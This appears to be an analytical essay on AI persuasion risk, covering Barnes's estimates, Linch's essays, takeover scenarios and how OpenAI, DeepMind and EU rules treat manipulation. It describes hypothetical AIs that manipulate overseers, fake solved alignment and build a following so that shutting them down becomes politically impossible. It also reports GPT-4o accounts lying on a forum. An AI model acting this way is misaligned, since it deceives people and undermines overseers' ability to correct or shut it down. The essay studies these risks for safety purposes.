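*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) describes what competent persuasion would look like. In the most demanding version, a person who knows that an AI may lie to them or show them fake videos talks to it for as long as they like, and still has a 50% chance of ending up trusting it above all other sources for the next few days.

Two other versions need less skill. In one, an AI companion influences someone's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. In the other, an assistant is so reliable on everyday matters that its user also trusts it on questions they can't check, and lets it filter their news. Barnes estimated how likely each version was to be possible at least a year before AI could plan over long periods, given about $100 million of dedicated effort. The estimates, which Barnes called "very made-up", were 15% for the most demanding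 version and 30% for each of the others.

At $20 an hour, that budget would pay for 5 million hours of practice conversations, or 30 million ten-minute chats, each followed by a question about what the person now believes. The answers would be an imperfect measure of influence, because people's stated opinions may not last or affect what they do.

Barnes estimated that persuasion as a separate threat was about a tenth as large as the usual alignment failures, in which an AI seeks power. But Barnes also suggested that large-scale persuasion would play a significant part in about a quarter of catastrophes resembling alignment failure, and that almost all would involve some deception. If the chance of such a failure is 10%, the risk from persuasion as a separate threat is about 1%, while the chance of a catastrophe in which mass persuasion plays a significant part is about 2.5%. Someone who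 ranks risks by their original cause will therefore give persuasion less weight than someone who asks which capabilities make a catastrophe possible.

By the time of publication, Barnes thought the essay had focused too much on whether dangerous persuasion would arrive before power-seeking AI, and that the bigger risk might be solving alignment only in the narrow sense. AI would do what people ask, but persuasion would still distort their thinking about what they want. This is close to Dai's original concern.

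### What superhuman persuasion would mean

In late 2026 Forethought published two essays by Linch. In one, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) considers persuasion among the most important AI capabilities to worry about, and disagrees with safety researchers who treat it as one risk among many to track. Forethought's own *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) had listed "epistemic disruption" as one of ten challenges, alongside AI takeover and space governance.

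Linch uses "persuasion" broadly to include lies, misleading selections of true facts, appeals to emotion or identity, and attempts to change what people expect others to do. For example, a rumour that all the other generals support a coup can become true because generals believe it. Linch excludes unskilled threats and bribes.

The essays distinguish four levels of skill:

- **Median human:** an ordinary person.
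- **Median professional:** a typical salesperson making a sale, or a typical diplomat in a negotiation.
- **Peak human:** the best people in a field, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion.
- **Superhuman:** meaningfully better than the best people in several important respects.

An AI would be superhumanly persuasive in this sense if it were substantially better than Zhou Enlai at diplomacy and than the best executives at office politics, even if it couldn't hypnotize people or write a sentence that nobody can resist.

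In December, Linch rated mid-2026 AI systems between the professional and peak levels at persuasion in the laboratory, but between the median human and professional levels in the world. The laboratory results mostly come from single text conversations, while persuasion in the world also includes maintaining long relationships, tricking employees into giving access, and building movements. Industries that depend on persuasion also seem to use language models about as much as other office work, and far less than software engineering. Linch would expect heavier use if AI were already as good as a typical professional at many persuasive tasks. However, companies may hold back for other reasons, such as the risk that a chatbot will embarrass them in front of customers.

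Laboratory tests may also understate how persuasive models can be. Linch compares two measurements of GPT-4o on arguments like those in ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When OpenAI paid contractors to rate written arguments, the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o on the forum, its accounts reached the 98th percentile of real users. The accounts lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor.

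The two percentiles are not directly comparable, because one study had contractors rate the quality of arguments and the other measured whether real users changed their minds. The forum is also a favourable place to persuade people, since they go there expecting to hear good arguments. Linch thinks the lying matters more than the percentile. Anyone seriously trying to manipulate people with AI would also ignore research ethics, so experiments that forbid such tactics may miss much of the danger.

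### Why persuasion appears in early takeover scenarios

Linch argues that superhuman manipulation would play a major part in many of the most likely early paths to an AI takeover. An AI that runs in a data centre depends on people for electricity, repairs and new chips, and those people can switch it off. Until robots can do this work, an AI trying to take over needs people to help it, or at least not to interfere.

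*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* (2026) describes how an AI might get that help. The AI could support several ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. The essay responds to a friend's objection that power is a competitive market, where society notices new tricks and adapts to them, whereas software stays vulnerable until somebody fixes it. It replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took control of states with only human abilities. Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could also wait for a crisis.

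Those examples show that one person can take over a state, but not that anyone can do it reliably, since far more people have tried and failed. Backing many people also increases the risk of discovery. Suppose each of ten proxies independently has a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance of exposing the plan. Then there is about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds and about a 65% chance that at least one exposes the plan.

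An AI might not need a mass movement if it could influence a few leaders of AI companies, who would be a more direct target. These leaders already expect AI to turn out well, their companies' products write code that runs almost everywhere, and hundreds of millions of people talk to their chatbots.

One commenter asked what an AI would do with this influence if it still needed people to keep civilisation running. Another answered that it would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up robot production, and take over once it no longer needed human workers. The second commenter added that, apart from the takeover, much the same would happen if alignment really had been solved. Public confidence and a successful robot industry would therefore be poor evidence of safety. Overseers would need test results that didn't reach them through the AI being tested.

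### An AI that builds public support first

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that makes itself politically impossible to shut down before it tries anything openly hostile. The "cocoon" is the human supporters who protect the AI while it is still vulnerable.

The AI begins with people who are ready to believe in it. It encourages a quasi-religious following but also gives less devout people a reason to join. Believers see it as a wise, almost divine being. More sceptical supporters treat the religious language as a metaphor for a partnership that brings prosperity. The most cynical think the AI will win whatever they do, so they may as well be on its side. Both sceptical groups have a reason not to correct the believers.

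The movement then grows by ordinary political means. Its members have rights, so an attack on the AI starts to look like an attack on them. If the movement brings people money or status, others join without sharing its beliefs. The company that runs the AI profits from the members' attention and may tolerate behaviour it would otherwise stop. The AI starts to seek control of physical infrastructure only when a shutdown would provoke wide opposition.

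This scenario needs several things to be true at once. The AI must have goals that conflict with people's and be able to pursue them over years. It must understand people well and have permission to talk to a great many of them. Seizing infrastructure directly must be impossible or too risky, and AI progress must stay in this intermediate state long enough for a movement to grow. One AI, or a closely coordinated group, must be far ahead of the rest, or a rival would probably find a quicker route to power.

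The essay rated how favourable conditions were to the threat, with 10 the most favourable. It gave 3 to long-term planning, 3 to the ability to influence beliefs, 2 to the dominance of a single AI, and 8 to how unthinkable an immediate shutdown of AI would be. These scores are one writer's impressions, and AI agents have since become much better at long tasks. That improvement supports the scenario's assumption about long-term planning, but the scenario also assumes a long intermediate period, which faster progress makes less likely.

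The campaign to restore GPT-4o resembles an early part of this story because users defended a model against its developer. But the story centers on a model that plans to gain users' protection, and GPT-4o did not do that. To look for this scenario in real life, one could check whether a model gives different groups incompatible accounts of itself, and whether it does so more often when people are discussing its removal.

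### An AI that changes values openly

*Partial value takeover without world takeover* considers an AI that has unusual values but no realistic chance of seizing power. Its example is an AI that wants red vertical stripes to appear near the letter X. The AI would not need to hide this goal. It might design an attractive logo with an X and stripes, invent an emoji, or spread a slang word for things that happen near red stripes. If it talks to billions of people, it could also imply that fashionable people like stripes.

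Open persuasion can be better for the AI than a secret bid for total control. Suppose a secret bid has a 0.1% chance of winning the whole future and otherwise gains nothing, while open persuasion has a 20% chance of giving the AI lasting influence over 1% of the future. On average, persuasion gains the AI 0.2% of the future, twice as much as the secret bid.

The calculation assumes that the AI values 1% of the future one hundredth as much as all of it. If it wanted all matter turned into stripes, a small share might be almost worthless to it, and the secret bid would look better. The changes also have to last, because fashions that fade would leave the AI with little. Finally, its developer has to let it continue. A company that noticed its chatbot promoting stripes would probably retrain it, so the strategy works best for values that seem harmless or help to sell the product.

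An AI of this kind would be easier to detect than one that hides its aims, but people who detected it might not object. A monitor that looks for lies would find none, as with the honest deals that Binder describes. The result isn't obviously bad either, since both sides gain if people enjoy the new symbols and lose nothing they care about. The danger is greater with values that crowd out others, and with several small changes that people would have refused if proposed together.

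### The case against

The most direct objection is that AI influence has had little effect so far. The 2026 midterm elections showed few signs of mass persuasion by AI, and Linch gives such observations more weight than the laboratory results. This is good evidence that current systems don't control public opinion, but weaker evidence that they don't influence overseers, because a model can mislead one reviewer without being able to sway an election.

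Future systems may also be limited in how well they can persuade people. Barnes points out that evolution favoured people who could manipulate others without being manipulated themselves, so there should be few easy ways to change how someone acts on important matters. Evolution put no comparable pressure on people to be good at mathematics or programming, where AI also gets quick and clear feedback. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* therefore expects superhuman mathematics long before superhuman persuasion. Others suspect that neither people nor AI can become much better at mass persuasion than the best people are now, because crowds are unpredictable and resist hostile messages.

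These limits may not hold in long relationships. Barnes notes that the evolutionary argument applies best to short encounters with strangers. People have always let friends and partners influence them. Most human persuaders also have limited time, while an AI can talk to millions of people for as long as each of them likes.

Competition might also protect people. If many people have persuasive AI, rivals can expose flaws in each other's claims, as politicians' human advisers already do. This protection weakens if most officials use the same model, or if each official's assistant decides which opposing arguments to show them. It would also fail if Dai is right that manipulating people is easier than defending them, because more AI on every side would produce more successful manipulation. In that case, the bigger problem might be that officials can no longer follow the issues without AI, rather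 than that AI argues brilliantly.

Dangers other than persuasion may arrive first. A model can break into a server without persuading anyone. People could also lose control without changing their minds, through the economic dependence that drives gradual disempowerment. And if AI can automate AI research, it may quickly become so capable at hacking, planning or robotics that persuasion is only one of its options.

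Linch accepts part of this objection. Most of the December essay was written before a November report by the evaluation group METR on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research, and leans towards seeing a pause in AI development as the higher priority.

That concession weakens the case that persuasion is an early and separate route to takeover, but it weakens the argument about oversight less. If AI does most of the research, the people in charge will learn of its findings largely from AI-written reports and will have to decide quickly whether to continue. Influence on a few dozen people could then matter more than it does today.

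### Would a well-aligned model influence people?

The argument that solving alignment would also solve this problem holds for deliberate manipulation. A well-aligned model wouldn't plan to deceive its overseers, and developers have good reason to work on preventing deliberate manipulation first.

A model can also influence people without intending to. Linch separates "strategic" persuasion, such as a deliberate lie, from "metastrategic" persuasion, in which the process that shaped a model's habits has favoured influence. Sycophancy is an example of metastrategic persuasion, because training has made agreement a habit. A sycophantic model can therefore mislead people without deciding to, even while following a rule against trying to manipulate them.

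Honest help can also have this effect. Suppose an official asks a model whether AI systems should have legal rights. The model gives the best argument it can find, but the argument contains a subtle mistake and the official can't rebut it. Such conversations will usually improve people's views if Dalrymple is right that capable models tend towards goodness, but if he is wrong, they could spread the same mistake to everyone who asks.

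If alignment is defined so that a model that distorts people's judgement never counts as aligned, the objection is correct, but only by definition. Developers would still need to tell distortion from improvement, which is the difficulty Dai's critics raised. Influence is part of alignment in this sense, because a developer who can't measure it can't know whether people's approval of a model is deserved.

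### How companies and regulators rank the risk

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy the company uses to decide when a model needs special safeguards, tracked persuasion as a risk along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model reached the "Critical" level for persuasion if it could create content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief that goes against their own interests.

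OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced in April that the company would handle persuasion outside the framework. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI also left persuasion off its list of research categories for risks that don't yet meet these criteria. That list does include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and undermining safeguards. These two categories could cover some ways of misleading overseers.

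The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable fits a cyberattack better than a slow change in opinion. But influence can become hard to remedy if it makes the people who would have to notice it less able to do so. A framework built around sudden harms will tend to miss this.

OpenAI said it would rely instead on its guidelines for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures can reduce manipulation, but none sets a level of persuasive ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards before release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but argued that this doesn't excuse the company. Fortune (2025) reported similar criticism of the removal and praise for the clearer risk categories elsewhere in the framework.

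The framework may change again. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, after its Astra model approached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework and rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

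Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The threshold mainly covers people using a model to manipulate others, so it would be a poor fit for a model that gradually made its own reviewers less careful.

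European rules cover both AI products and the most capable models. The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only to techniques that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so it may not cover small shifts in many people's opinions.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This includes attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it, so OpenAI has agreed to assess this risk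 in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks it.

Model guidelines govern individual replies. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to be sycophantic and not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, including through selective emphasis or the omission of relevant facts. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, Claude is probably manipulating them. The constitution also asks Claude to be careful about promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people at once.

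A disclosure test works best when the model can recognise what it is doing. It would rule out the hidden arguments about basic income, but it might not catch a habit of agreement that the model treats as kindness. Developers can look for such habits by measuring how people's judgement changes after they use a model. None of these policies limits how far a model may shift the judgement of the staff who decide whether to release it.
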